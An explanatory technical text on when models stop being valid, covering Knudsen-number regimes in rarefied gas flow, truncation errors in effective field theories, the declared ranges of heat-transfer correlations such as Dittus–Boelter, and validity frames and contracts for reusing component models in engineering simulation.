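Engineers usually treat a gas as a continuous substance with a density, velocity and temperature at every point, and the Navier–Stokes equations are the standard way to model it. The Boltzmann equation is the better theory for a dilute gas. It describes how the molecules' velocities are distributed and how collisions change that distribution.

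The small parameter is the Knudsen number, after the physicist who ran the pioneering experiments in 1909:

$$\mathrm{Kn}=\frac{\lambda}{L}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, and $L$ is a characteristic length of the flow, such as the height of a channel. In air at sea level $\lambda$ is about 65 nanometres, so the Knudsen number is less than 0.0001 in a 1-millimetre channel but 0.065 in a 1-micrometre one. The mean free path grows as the pressure falls, so the same problem arises for spacecraft entering the atmosphere.

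When the Knudsen number is small, molecules collide so often that the gas stays close to local equilibrium. The solution of the Boltzmann equation can then be expanded in powers of the Knudsen number. At lowest order, the expansion gives the Euler equations, which have no viscosity or heat conduction, and at the next order it gives the Navier–Stokes equations. The table follows the usual regime boundaries given in *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (2022).

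| Knudsen number | Regime | What fails on entering it | What modelers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Continuum | Nothing, for most purposes | Navier–Stokes, with the gas at a wall moving with the wall |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Slip | The assumption that the gas sticks to the wall and has the wall's temperature | Navier–Stokes with a velocity slip and a temperature jump at the wall |
| 0.1 to 10 | Transition | The proportionality of stress to strain rate, and of heat flow to temperature gradient | The Boltzmann equation or simulations of molecules |
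| Above 10 | Free molecular | Collective behavior, since molecules hit walls far more often than each other | Calculations that ignore collisions between molecules |

The transition regime is the hardest to model because, according to *Fluid Velocity Slip and Temperature Jump at a Solid Surface* (2017), collisions between molecules and collisions with surfaces matter equally there, so neither can be neglected.

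The Knudsen number comes from theory, but Gad-el-Hak (1999) points out in *The Fluid Mechanics of Microdevices* that researchers determined the boundaries empirically, so they are only approximate for any particular geometry. Sources also disagree about them. *The structure of shock waves as a test of Brenner's modifications* puts the limit for Navier–Stokes without slip at 0.01, ten times the figure in the table.

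A threshold such as 0.001 or 0.01 is a rule of thumb unless it comes with a quantity of interest and a tolerance. Consider gas driven by pressure through a flat channel of height $L$. In the simplest slip model, which assumes that molecules leave the wall in random directions, the gas slides along the wall at a speed equal to the mean free path $\lambda$ times the velocity gradient there. This slip raises the flow rate by a factor of $1+6\,\mathrm{Kn}$ over the standard solution. Ignoring it causes an error of 0.6% at a Knudsen number of 0.001, but 6% at 0.01, so a user with a tolerance of 1% can ignore slip only up to about 0.0017. If the quantity of interest is instead the drag between two plates sliding past each other, the error is only $2\,\mathrm{Kn}$, and the same user can go up to 0.005.

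The choice of $L$ can matter as much as the threshold. A spacecraft may be several metres long, while the density around it changes over a much shorter distance in a shock wave. Gad-el-Hak therefore prefers to define $L$ by how steeply a quantity such as density varies. This gives a Knudsen number for each point in the flow, and the 2022 paper on continuum breakdown cites 0.05 as the critical value. Boyd reviews several alternative measures and proposes another in *Predicting Breakdown of the Continuum Equations Under Rarefied Flow Conditions*.

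The Navier–Stokes equations can fail because the system is too small or because the gas changes too fast to stay near equilibrium. In many flows these conditions are equivalent, but *Generalized Knudsen Number for Unsteady Fluid Flow* (Kara, Yakhot and Ekinci, 2017) shows that they can differ when the flow oscillates. The relevant small parameter may then be the frequency multiplied by the gas's relaxation time, so a validity statement that limits only $\lambda/L$ would omit a necessary limit.

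One safeguard is to run two methods where their domains should overlap. The NASA study *Aerothermodynamic Characteristics in the Hypersonic Continuum-Rarefied Transitional Regime* examines heating on the noses and wing edges of small spacecraft at Knudsen numbers from 0.001 to 100. It uses continuum and molecular simulations at 0.01, and molecular simulations with and without collisions at 10. A disagreement at either point would show that at least one method was outside its domain.

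### Effective field theories

Particle and nuclear physicists have made truncation into a general way of building theories. An effective field theory describes a system at low energy without including particles or structure that matter only at higher energy. Its results are series in the ratio of the energy or momentum of the process, $p$, to a cutoff scale $\Lambda_b$:

$$y=y_{\text{ref}}\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}c_n\left(\frac{p}{\Lambda_b}\right)^n$$

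Here $y$ is the quantity of interest, $y_{\text{ref}}$ sets its overall size, and the coefficients $c_n$ should be neither very large nor very small. Nuclear physicists call $\Lambda_b$ the breakdown scale and reserve "cutoff" for an artificial parameter that suppresses high momenta in a calculation. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) stresses this distinction.

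The lightest ingredient that an effective field theory omits sets its breakdown scale. Chiral effective field theory, the standard approach to forces between protons and neutrons (nucleons), includes the pion, whose mass is about 140 MeV in energy units, but omits heavier particles. Its breakdown scale in collisions between two nucleons is around 600 MeV. In a simpler theory that also omits the pion, the breakdown scale is roughly the pion mass.

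Suppose a physicist has calculated all terms through the fourth power. With $\Lambda_b=600$ MeV and coefficients of about 1, the first omitted term is 0.4% at a momentum of 200 MeV and 13% at 400 MeV. *Uncertainties with low-resolution nuclear forces* (2025) uses the first omitted term in this way. Unlike the pendulum's next coefficient, which can be calculated, the next coefficient here is unknown, because the underlying theory of quarks and gluons is too hard to solve for most nuclear problems and each new order brings in constants that physicists must fit to data.

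Bayesian methods estimate the omitted coefficients from the calculated ones. The physicist computes the quantity at each available order, converts the changes between orders into coefficients, and assumes that the omitted coefficients are random draws from the same distribution. This gives a probability distribution for the truncation error, which is typically the largest uncertainty in modern calculations of light nuclei, according to *High-precision ab initio nuclear theory* (2026).

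Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, tested the assumption on 16 models of the nuclear force. In one model, the typical sizes of five successive coefficients were 0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so about 0.5 is a sensible guess for the next. A version of the same model with a lower artificial cutoff gave 0.40, 0.14, 0.9, 0.35 and 0.87. The method cannot handle this alternation, and they excluded that version from further analysis. They also checked whether the 68% intervals at one order contain the next order's result about 68% of the time. After they corrected an assumption about how the coefficients vary with scattering angle, the intervals did well for the two models they show. This check compares one calculation with another, so it tests the truncation error bars but not the agreement with experiment.

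The breakdown scale was harder to estimate. In five of six models, the estimate from the first two coefficients differed from the higher-order estimate by much more than its error bars. In the most extreme case, the estimate rose from 520 to 840 MeV, which shrinks a fifth-power term to less than a tenth of its former size. Error bars based on only a few orders can therefore be badly wrong.

Recent applications still have to choose a scale. *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026), on the reaction that starts the Sun's energy production, uses 550 MeV. This is an average over force models whose individual values range from below 500 MeV to about 770 MeV, the mass of the rho meson, which the theory omits. *Antinucleon–nucleon interaction at next-to-next-to-leading order in covariant chiral effective field theory* (2026) sets the scale at 700 MeV and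 calculates 68% intervals for collisions between matter and antimatter particles. It calls these estimates "conditional" because the lowest-order calculation uses a different interaction from the higher-order ones.

The same theory can also break down at different scales for different quantities. Ekström, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for $g_A$ and $m_N$*, applied the Bayesian method to a single proton or neutron and found a breakdown scale of about 490 MeV for its mass but only about 230 MeV for its axial coupling, which governs processes such as neutron decay. For pions alone, physicists customarily assume 770 MeV or more. The low value appears to come from the Delta, an excited state only about 290 MeV heavier than the proton, which this version of the theory leaves out.

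Computer simulations of quarks and gluons often use pions heavier than the real ones, and physicists rely on the expansion to correct the results. At a pion mass of 300 MeV, the expansion parameter is about 0.6 for the mass but 1.3 for the axial coupling, so the higher-order terms for the coupling would tend to grow instead of shrink.

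## Limits set by the data behind an engineering correlation

Turbulent flow in a pipe has no small parameter, like the pendulum's, that lets a modeler calculate the error of a simple formula, so engineers measure the flow and fit a formula to the results. They call the formula a correlation and use it to size equipment from car radiators to reactor cores. Handbooks usually print each correlation with the ranges of conditions over which it should hold.

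Engineers often need the heat transfer coefficient $h$, the heat flow per unit of wall area per degree of temperature difference between the wall and the fluid. In a long, smooth, round pipe, it depends on the diameter $D$, the flow speed $u$, and the fluid's density $\rho$, viscosity $\mu$, specific heat $c_p$ and thermal conductivity $k$. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take a million experiments.

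### Dimensionless groups

A physical law cannot depend on whether someone measures in metres or in feet. The seven quantities above involve four basic units (mass, length, time and temperature), so the law that connects them reduces to a relation among three pure numbers:

$$\mathrm{Nu}=\frac{hD}{k},\qquad \mathrm{Re}=\frac{\rho uD}{\mu},\qquad \mathrm{Pr}=\frac{\mu c_p}{k}$$

The Nusselt number, Nu, is the ratio of the actual heat transfer to conduction through a layer of still fluid as thick as the pipe is wide. The Reynolds number, Re, is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, and the flow is turbulent when Re is high. The Prandtl number, Pr, is the ratio of the fluid's momentum diffusivity to its thermal diffusivity. It is about 0.7 for air, 2 to 9 for water at ordinary temperatures, often above 100 for oils and below 0.05 for liquid metals.

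Water moving at 1 metre per second through a 20-millimetre pipe has the same Reynolds and Prandtl numbers as water at the same temperature moving at half that speed through a 40-millimetre pipe. The Nusselt number is therefore also the same, and $h$ in the wider pipe is half as large. Results from one fluid can even be applied to another. *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow* (Meyer, Everts and colleagues, 2019) includes data from tests of biphenyl, an organic liquid, at Prandtl numbers of 4.1 to 6.4, which water also has.

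All this assumes that the pipes have the same shape and that the list of variables omits nothing important. Roughness, a short pipe or a large change in viscosity near a hot wall can make the second assumption false. Steele (2025) developed corrections for gas flows in which buoyancy or acceleration damps the turbulence and weakens heat transfer, and added them to the reactor simulation program RELAP5-3D. Similarly, small test rigs for reactors can seldom match every relevant dimensionless group at once. As for shape, *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem* (2025) notes that most correlations hold only for a narrow range of geometries, and proposes length scales that would let existing formulas cover more of them.

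### The Dittus–Boelter formula

The best-known correlation for turbulent heat transfer in pipes is

$$\mathrm{Nu}=0.023\,\mathrm{Re}^{0.8}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{n}$$

with $n=0.4$ when the fluid is being heated and 0.3 when it is being cooled. It carries the names of Dittus and Boelter, who published a paper on car radiators in 1930, but Williams (2011), in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, found conclusive evidence that the modern version originated with McAdams. According to Bell (2016), in *Source code for ht.conv_internal*, part of a Python library for engineers, the original coefficients were 0.0243 for heating and 0.0265 for cooling.

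The declared range also varies by source. The table adds a university course sheet (BYU's *Internal Flow*) and the documentation of another software library (*Internal Forced Convection*).

| Where the range appears | Reynolds number | Prandtl number | Pipe length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 3,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.7 to 120 | None given |
| Bell | 10,000 and above | 0.6 to 160 | At least 10 diameters |
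| BYU | Above 10,000 | 0.7 to 160 | More than 60 diameters |
| *Internal Forced Convection* | 10,000 to 120,000 | 0.6 to 160 | None given |

The formula applies only above a minimum pipe length because the fluid takes some distance to settle into a steady pattern, and heat transfer is higher before it does. Dittus and Boelter left length out of the formula because their data came from very long pipes.

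Nuclear Power, an engineering reference site, warns that the formula can be off by as much as 25%. Meyer and colleagues tested it against 1,180 measurements of their own, on water and on water containing carbon nanotubes, and another 1,147 published between 1913 and 2016. The average error was 14% on the new measurements and 17% on the published ones, and about a quarter of the new measurements differed from the formula by more than 20%.

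Whether this counts against the formula depends on which range one accepts. About two-thirds of the new measurements come from test series that stopped at a Reynolds number of roughly 11,000 or lower, and the formula did worst at the low end. Most of those failures lie inside the range that Meyer and colleagues list but outside the other three.

### The Gnielinski correlation

Volker Gnielinski's correlation of 1976 uses the pipe's friction factor $f$, which engineers can measure or calculate from the Reynolds number:

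$$\mathrm{Nu}=\frac{(f/8)(\mathrm{Re}-1000)\,\mathrm{Pr}}{1+12.7\sqrt{f/8}\,(\mathrm{Pr}^{2/3}-1)}$$

The full version multiplies this by corrections for short pipes and for fluid properties that vary near the wall. Gnielinski took the general form from an earlier correlation by Petukhov and subtracted 1,000 from the Reynolds number to improve the fit at the low end. Meyer and colleagues give the range of Gnielinski's correlation as Reynolds numbers from 2,300 to 1,000,000 and Prandtl numbers from 0.6 to 100,000. It is based on about 800 measurements from the literature and matched nearly 90% of them to within 20%. Nobody knows how accurate those measurements were, because journals at the time did not require an uncertainty analysis.

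Here is how the correlations did in the re-test, with a new one that Meyer and colleagues fitted to their own data:

| Correlation | New data: average error | New data: within 10% | Published data: average error | Published data: within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dittus–Boelter | 14% | 38% | 17% | 40% |
| Petukhov | 8.5% | 72% | 13% | 54% |
| Gnielinski | 8.0% | 70% | 15% | 47% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 4.4% | 95% | 15% | 50% |

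The last row shows why accuracy figures calculated from the fitted data should be treated with caution. The new correlation's average error more than triples on older published measurements by other researchers, which cover a far wider range of fluids. Some of that increase must come from error in the older measurements, but the amount can't be determined without their uncertainties. These measurements are also a lenient test of Gnielinski's correlation, because he had used many of the same experiments.

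### A liquid metal in the wrong formula

Suppose an engineer designs a cooling loop for a liquid metal with a Prandtl number of 0.01, flowing at a Reynolds number of 100,000. Dittus–Boelter gives

$$\mathrm{Nu}=0.023\times 100{,}000^{0.8}\times 0.01^{0.4}\approx 36$$

The usual reference for liquid metals is a relation that R. N. Lyon simplified from theoretical work by Martinelli. It uses the Péclet number, $\mathrm{Pe}=\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{Pr}$, which is 1,000 here:

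$$\mathrm{Nu}=7+0.025\,\mathrm{Pe}^{0.8}\approx 13$$

Dittus–Boelter is too high by a factor of almost three. Gnielinski's correlation, also out of range, is too low, giving about 5. For air at the same Reynolds number, the two formulas differ by only about 12%.

The cause is the way heat crosses the pipe. In air or water, turbulent eddies carry heat through the middle of the flow, and most of the resistance is in a thin layer beside the wall. A liquid metal conducts heat so well that conduction matters across the whole pipe. *Review of data and correlations for turbulent forced convective heat transfer* (Pacio, Marocco and Wetzel, 2014) cites an estimate that eddies carry more heat than conduction does only above a Reynolds number of 60,000 for a lead-bismuth alloy and 214,000 for sodium. Both thresholds correspond to Péclet numbers above 1,500, so conduction still dominates in the engineer's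 loop.

Dittus–Boelter can be rewritten as $0.023\,\mathrm{Pe}^{0.8}\,\mathrm{Pr}^{-0.4}$, which resembles the second term of Lyon's relation except for the factor $\mathrm{Pr}^{-0.4}$. That factor is close to 1 for air and gives a good fit to ordinary fluids, but it is 6.3 at a Prandtl number of 0.01. The formula also lacks Lyon's constant 7, which represents the conduction that remains when the eddies contribute little. Omitting this constant lowers the prediction, which partly offsets the error from the Prandtl factor.

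Lyon's relation also has limits, because it assumes that eddies carry heat as effectively as they carry momentum, which is not so in liquid metals. In *Review of Experimental Investigations of Liquid-Metal Heat Transfer*, a 1950s report for NASA's predecessor, Lubarsky and Kaufman recalculated earlier experiments on a consistent basis and found most of the data below the theoretical predictions. Pacio and colleagues later compared 15 correlations with 1,014 measurements. Lyon's relation was 31% too high on average, and only 36% of the measurements were within 20% of it, so they recommend treating it as an upper limit. The best single formula for all the metals, by Skupinski and colleagues, had 68% of the measurements within 20% of it. For the engineer's loop, this formula gives a Nusselt number of about 10, so Dittus–Boelter is really three and a half times too high. An engineer who used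 Dittus–Boelter and expected the pipe wall to be 20°C hotter than the metal would find it about 70°C hotter.

In the experiments behind these figures, Nusselt numbers measured at similar Péclet numbers differ by up to 50% in either direction. Some are below 4.36, the theoretical value for smooth, laminar flow. Pacio and colleagues attribute these low values to practical faults such as gas trapped between the metal and the wall.

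*Mean temperature profiles in turbulent internal flows* (Pirozzoli and Modesti, 2024) offers another check, using simulations that solve the equations of fluid motion directly, without a fitted turbulence model. The table compares the simulated Nusselt numbers at a Reynolds number of 44,000 with values from the two correlations.

| Prandtl number | Simulation | Dittus–Boelter | Gnielinski |
|---|---|---|---|
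| 0.0125 | 8.7 | 20.7 (+138%) | 3.9 (−56%) |
| 0.0625 | 20.2 | 39.3 (+95%) | 16.3 (−19%) |
| 0.25 | 51.4 | 68.5 (+33%) | 48.2 (−6%) |
| 0.5 | 79.0 | 90.4 (+14%) | 76.7 (−3%) |
| 1 | 117 | 119 (+2%) | 116 (−1%) |
| 4 | 230 | 208 (−10%) | 232 (+1%) |
| 16 | 419 | 362 (−14%) | 410 (−2%) |

With a tolerance of 25%, the lower Prandtl number limit for Dittus–Boelter is between 0.25 and 0.5 at this Reynolds number, not far below the declared 0.6 or 0.7. Gnielinski's correlation is still within that tolerance at a Prandtl number of 0.0625, about a tenth of its declared lower limit. At 0.0125 it gives a Nusselt number below the laminar value, which is physically absurd.

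### How far the data reach

A correlation's declared range can extend well beyond the measurements behind it. Meyer and colleagues found that the turbulent experiments behind the classic correlations went no higher than a Reynolds number of 401,600 and, to their knowledge, a Prandtl number of 276. Gnielinski's correlation has an upper Prandtl limit of 100,000, about 360 times that value. Some of the older experiments behind it used more viscous liquids, but many of those flows were laminar, because making a viscous oil flow turbulently takes a great deal of pressure. The extrapolation has some basis, since Petukhov derived the form of the equation partly by analysis, but a user who sees only the range cannot tell which part the data cover.

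The data are also unevenly spread within the ranges. In the collection that Meyer and colleagues used, the tests at the highest Reynolds numbers had Prandtl numbers of 4.1 to 6.4, and no test with a Prandtl number above 100 went beyond a Reynolds number of about 13,000. The collection therefore has no tests where both numbers are high. It also has none at Prandtl numbers between 0.75, the highest value for the gases, and 1.7, the value for the hottest water. This second gap is less worrying because it has data on both sides and the simulation at a Prandtl number of 1 agrees with both formulas.

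A correlation built on data from the right shape of channel can still fail if the new conditions differ in other ways. Reactor designers need to know the critical heat flux, the heat flux at which vapour starts to insulate a heated surface and the surface temperature jumps. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) tested correlations for it on 60 measurements from rectangular channels. The Sudo–Kaminaga correlation, built on data from rectangular channels, had an average error of 48%, while two correlations built on data from round tubes had average errors below 20%.

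### What gets lost in copying

Some published ranges for the same correlation differ enough to change a decision. For Colburn's correlation, a close relative of Dittus–Boelter, Meyer and colleagues list Prandtl numbers from 0.7 to 160. Bell, following a handbook, gives 0.5 to 3, which rules out most uses with water. Yet in the re-test, where Prandtl numbers ran from 3 to 10, Colburn's correlation predicted 99% of the new measurements to within 20%, so an engineer who followed the handbook would have rejected a good formula.

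The formula can also change. Bell points out that the turbulent correlation usually credited to Sieder and Tate is not in the paper everyone cites for it, and that its coefficient appears as either 0.027 or 0.023, a difference of 17%, for reasons nobody knows. In notes on a formula for laminar flow, Bell gives the Prandtl range as 0.7 to 16,700 and mistakenly describes the top of it as "liquid metals", which have low Prandtl numbers. Bell also restricts this formula to Reynolds numbers below 10,000 and warns of "very false results" outside the limits, but then demonstrates it at 100,000.

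Code for a correlation can still run when these limits are exceeded. Bell's function for Dittus–Boelter lists the range in its notes but does not check it, so for the liquid metal above it returns a Nusselt number of 36 with no warning. A few extra lines could check the Reynolds and Prandtl numbers, but not the pipe's length, because that is not an input to the function. Engineers who used Crater, a formula for debris damage to the space shuttle's tiles, likewise had to judge for themselves how far to trust a result outside its data.

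In large simulation programs, correlations are several layers below anything the user sees. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the reactor codes RELAP5 and TRACE and finds that their equations for mass, momentum and energy are almost identical but their built-in correlations are very different, so evidence gathered with one code may not apply to the other. Programmers also simplify correlations. According to the NRC's 1995 manual for RELAP5, two published corrections for boiling in bundles of tubes differed by about 8% in one comparison, less than the uncertainties involved, so the developers coded the simpler one to save computing time. This choice was reasonable, and because the manual records it, a later user with a tighter tolerance can reverse it.

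Some developers act on these limits. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026), which compares models within the reactor code CTF, left out the classic W-3 correlation because of its limited range. Huang and Farrell (2025), in *STS-4 Heat Transfer in Liquid Metals*, used flow simulations and found that heat transfer in liquid metals is much lower than predicted by their organization's general correlation, which is for Prandtl numbers above 0.5. They plan to add separate liquid-metal correlations to the organization's design method, with a gradual transition between these and the general correlation.

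## Validity frames for reusing component models

An engineer who takes a correlation from a handbook can read the valid range printed beside it, but in model-based systems engineering, software may choose the model. Engineers describe a machine as a set of connected component models, many of them from a library, and simulate it before building it. In design-space exploration, they give a solver a list of components, constraints and required properties, and the solver assembles and simulates many candidate designs.

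The solver follows rules set by engineers, such as which connections are legal. If the rules omit the limits of the component models, the solver can select a design that looks good only because one of the models is wrong under that design's conditions. Nobody can check every combination by hand. *Model Management at the Renault Virtual Simulation Team* (Hallak, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Renault, for example, has to manage thousands of simulation models. A validity frame stores a model's limits alongside the model, ideally in a form that software can check.

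### From experimental frames to validity frames

Zeigler's experimental frame describes the conditions of an experiment but contains no evidence that a model passed the experiment. *The experiment model and validity frame in M&S* (Denil, Klikovits and colleagues, 2017) proposed a frame with enough information to repeat a real-system experiment in simulation, so that an engineer can test or calibrate a model. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice* (Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea a practical structure and applied it to an electrical resistor.

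| Part of the frame | What it records | For the resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | The outputs that the model has to get right | The relation between voltage and current |
| Influencing factors | Features of the surroundings that the model does not control | Ambient temperature; frequency and amplitude of the signal |
| Experiments | The setup, inputs, simulator settings and measurements | A voltage source, a current sensor and a fixed temperature |
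| Validation procedure | How to compare the model with the measurements, and the tolerance | Raise the voltage step by step and compare the currents |
| Validity conditions | The ranges in which the model passed | A maximum voltage for each ambient temperature |

A validity frame includes the validation procedure as well as its result, so a later user who needs the model can repeat the procedure under new conditions.

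Van Acker, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Validity Frame Concept as Effort-Cutting Technique within the Verification and Validation*, wrote machine-readable validity frames for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The frames list each signal's range, unit and data type, the method and step size for solving the equations, and the compiler settings, since all of these can affect accuracy. Software then used the ranges to generate tests. In a test with random inputs, a safety function's output left its guaranteed range at three moments.

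A machine-readable record can still contain mistakes. The cruise control's frame divides distances into two classes, 0 to 25 metres and 26 to 100 metres, but the distance signal in the example is a decimal number, so a distance of 25.5 metres belongs to neither. Van Acker and colleagues warn that faulty or incomplete frames lead to nonsensical tests.

An influencing factor can be something other than a physical quantity, such as the turn signal in Biglari and Denil's *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023). Their two simpler models of highway traffic assume that the other cars stay in their lanes. When the car ahead signals a lane change, neither model applies, and a simulation of every car, which requires more computation, has to replace them. In their example, the car under control changes lanes if there is no signal and stays in its lane if there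 is one. They link the frames in a graph that records which model is a simplification of which, but they assume that the frames already exist and do not discuss how to build them. *Validity frame-enabled model-based engineering processes* (2024) describes how to create frames and update them as the models change, using a test bench that simulates a one-tenth-scale car.

### Ohm's law at 50 degrees

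Van Mierlo and colleagues model a resistor with a nominal resistance of 250 ohms in four ways. The simplest model is Ohm's law with a correction for temperature:

$$V=R_0\,\big(1+\alpha\,(T-T_0)\big)\,I$$

$V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, $R_0$ the resistance at the reference temperature $T_0$, and $\alpha$ the change in resistance per degree. The model sets the resistor's temperature $T$ equal to that of the surroundings. A second model also lets the current heat the resistor. A third adds the small capacitance and inductance that a real resistor has, which matter at high frequencies, and the fourth includes both effects. All four have the same electrical and thermal connections, so a solver can swap one for another without changing anything else in the circuit.

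In one simulation at constant voltage, Ohm's law gives a steady current of just under 0.39 amperes. With self-heating included, the current falls to just under 0.365 amperes, so the simple model overestimates the current by about 7%.

To find where Ohm's law stops being accurate enough, Van Mierlo and colleagues kept a real resistor in surroundings at 50°C, applied a series of constant voltages and measured the current. They then simulated the same experiment from 0 to 100 volts. The simulated current stayed within 0.001 amperes of the measured current up to 48.1 volts, so the validity condition at 50°C is 0 to 48.1 volts. This tolerance is about half a percent of the current at 48.1 volts. Elsewhere the paper gives the tolerance as 0.1 amperes, which is probably a slip. The models with and without self-heating differ by only about 0.025 amperes near 100 volts, so Ohm's law would meet a tolerance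 of 0.1 amperes at every voltage simulated.

The frame also stores how quickly the error grows beyond the limit. If self-heating is the only missing effect, the error should grow roughly with the cube of the voltage, because heating is proportional to the square of the voltage and current is proportional to the voltage. Going 10% over the limit would then raise the error by about a third, and doubling the voltage would multiply it by eight. Van Mierlo and colleagues suggest that an engineer could use this to allow some "stretch" in applications that are not safety-critical.

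The 48.1-volt limit holds at only one ambient temperature. When Van Mierlo and colleagues repeated the sweep at other temperatures, the maximum voltage varied linearly with temperature. Storing this linear relationship is safer than storing separate ranges for voltage and temperature.

Another resistor study shows that a declared validity range is partly inferred. Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, tested a constant-resistance model at five temperatures, allowing an error of 0.1 ohms. It passed at four of them, from 31°C to 144°C, and failed at 180°C, so the true limit is somewhere between 144°C and 180°C. They declared the model valid from 31°C to 144°C, which is cautious at the upper end but assumes that the model also holds between the tested temperatures. A model with temperature-dependent resistance passed all five tests.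 Mittal and colleagues also store the failures, which they say earlier work on frames had not done, so later users can see that the constant-resistance model was inadequate at 180°C.

### A filter that worked only in simulation

A high-pass filter lets rapidly varying electrical signals through and weakens slow ones. Van Mierlo and colleagues wanted one with a cut-off at about 460 hertz. It had to work with sources of 0.1 to 100 volts, at frequencies up to 1 megahertz and at ambient temperatures of 20°C to 50°C. They searched for a design using simple models of a resistor, a capacitor and an inductor, and required it to contain exactly one of each.

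The search produced a circuit whose simulated behavior matched the requirement almost perfectly, but measurements of the built circuit differed significantly from the simulation. The resistor model had been used outside the range given in its validity frame. The current was higher than the frame allowed, and the maximum valid voltage also fell quickly as the frequency rose.

If the solver has the frame during the search, it can reject such a design before anyone builds it. It can then look for a circuit that keeps every model within its range, which may require more components, or replace the simple model with a detailed one that is valid over a wider range but takes longer to simulate. The revised design has more components and uses detailed resistor models, and its measured behavior was close to the simulation.

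The experiment shows that a design search can exploit a model outside its range and that the frame detects this. It does not show how much of the original mismatch the resistor caused, because Van Mierlo and colleagues changed the circuit and the resistor model together. They also examined only the resistor's frame, although the capacitor and inductor models were idealized too.

### Combining models

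A frame for each component does not automatically provide a frame for the whole machine. Let $x$ be the conditions around the machine, $u_i(x)$ the resulting conditions at component $i$, and $D_i$ the domain of validity of that component's model. The frames can then support the use of the combined model at most in the set

$$\bigcap_i\{\,x : u_i(x)\in D_i\,\}$$

This is the set of surroundings in which every part of the machine stays within its own frame. But the conditions $u_i(x)$ are difficult to know. An engineer usually calculates the voltage across a resistor, for example, with the combined model itself. If that model underestimates the voltage, the check can pass when it should fail.

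Interactions can make the usable region smaller still. Van Mierlo and colleagues mention magnetic fields and effects between nearby components, neither of which appears in tests of a lone resistor. Even without such interactions, small errors in the component models can combine into a large relative error. Suppose a circuit's output depends on the difference between currents of 1.00 and 0.98 amperes, and each model is accurate to 1%. The difference is 0.02 amperes, and its error can be almost as large.

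*A Verification Framework for Component-Based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) defines a combination of component models as valid if its simulation is close to that of a perfect model, which represents perfect observations of the real system. Nobody has such a model, so engineers need to test the combination itself. Modelers typically rerun the individual models' validation experiments on the combined model, as *Automatic Reuse, Adaption, and Execution of Simulation Experiments via Provenance Patterns* (2021) describes. But experiments designed for the individual models may not reveal every interaction between them.

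The contracts that Braun and colleagues use for simulation models, which pair assumptions about the operating conditions with a guarantee of validity, come with a rule for combination. For two contracts with assumptions $A_1$ and $A_2$ and guarantees $G_1$ and $G_2$, the combined contract is

$$A=(A_1\cap A_2)\cup\neg(G_1\cap G_2),\qquad G=G_1\cap G_2$$

The combination provides the guarantees of both parts. Its assumption is more complicated because one part can meet another's requirements. For example, if a resistor model requires less than 48 volts and a voltage regulator in the same circuit guarantees less than 40, the circuit's user does not have to keep the voltage below 48 separately. The additional term removes such requirements from the combined assumption.

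The rule works only if the contracts are right and cover everything that matters. *Validity Frames for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Biglari, Denil and Gomes, illustrates how easily people can make mistakes when they combine contracts by hand. The paper uses a simulated car suspension and scores how smoothly it handles bumps. A spring stiffness of 12,000 newtons per metre does best at low speeds and 35,000 at high speeds, while 22,000 is a compromise. A design tuned at low speeds therefore has a narrower domain than the model used to tune it. For the softest of these springs, the contract guarantees a score of at least 0.65, give or take 0.05, at speeds below 25 metres per second. But the combined contract assigns that spring to speeds up to 30 metres per second, where the paper's simulations give a score of 0.58. The paper leaves a full theory of how to combine frames to future work.

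### Choosing models for driving tests

Braun and colleagues use such contracts to set up simulations of automated vehicles, and they also write one for each test case. Its assumption describes the driving scenario, and its guarantee specifies how accurate the variables that determine pass or fail must be.

The software first checks that the component models have matching data types and units and that each variable has no more than one source. It then combines the models' contracts and compares the result with the contract for the test. The setup is acceptable if it is valid throughout the scenario and at least as accurate as the test requires. Otherwise the software tries a different model. If several setups pass, it can choose the one that needs the least computation.

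For instance, a test of a gentle lane change may require the car's position to within half a metre. A "bicycle model", which merges the left and right wheels, might be accurate enough and would take less computation than a model of every moving part. A swerve at the limit of the tyres' grip might require the detailed model. If nothing in the library is good enough, the software can compare the test's requirements with what the existing models provide and derive a specification for the missing model. It can also convert the contracts into checks on the recorded simulation to detect when a model left its domain.

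Braun and colleagues assume that connecting the models adds no effects of its own, but they acknowledge that this is not always true. For example, a delay between two computers sharing a simulation can change the result. Somebody also has to write a contract for every model and test case, which creates a new scaling problem. Their worked example has two components and contains no real vehicle models or measurements, so whether the method saves work remains untested.

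The international standard ISO 11010-1 (ISO, 2022) takes a simpler approach. It provides a framework for assigning driving manoeuvres to classes of vehicle-dynamics model with a table, and leaves the specific requirements for the models to the user or to other regulations.

### Boundaries based on decisions

Contracts and frames are useful only if someone has already found the limits. In their 2025 work on lane changes, Biglari and Denil propose a way to find them when nobody has recorded a frame. Let $m_h(x)$ be the output of a detailed model under conditions $x$, $m_s(x)$ the output of a cheaper one, and $g$ the rule that turns an output into a decision. The cheap model's validity region is

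$$\mathcal V=\{\,x\in F : g(m_s(x))=g(m_h(x))\,\}$$

$F$ is the set of conditions that satisfy known constraints, such as a minimum speed. If the decision is a number, such as how hard to brake, the two decisions only have to agree within a tolerance.

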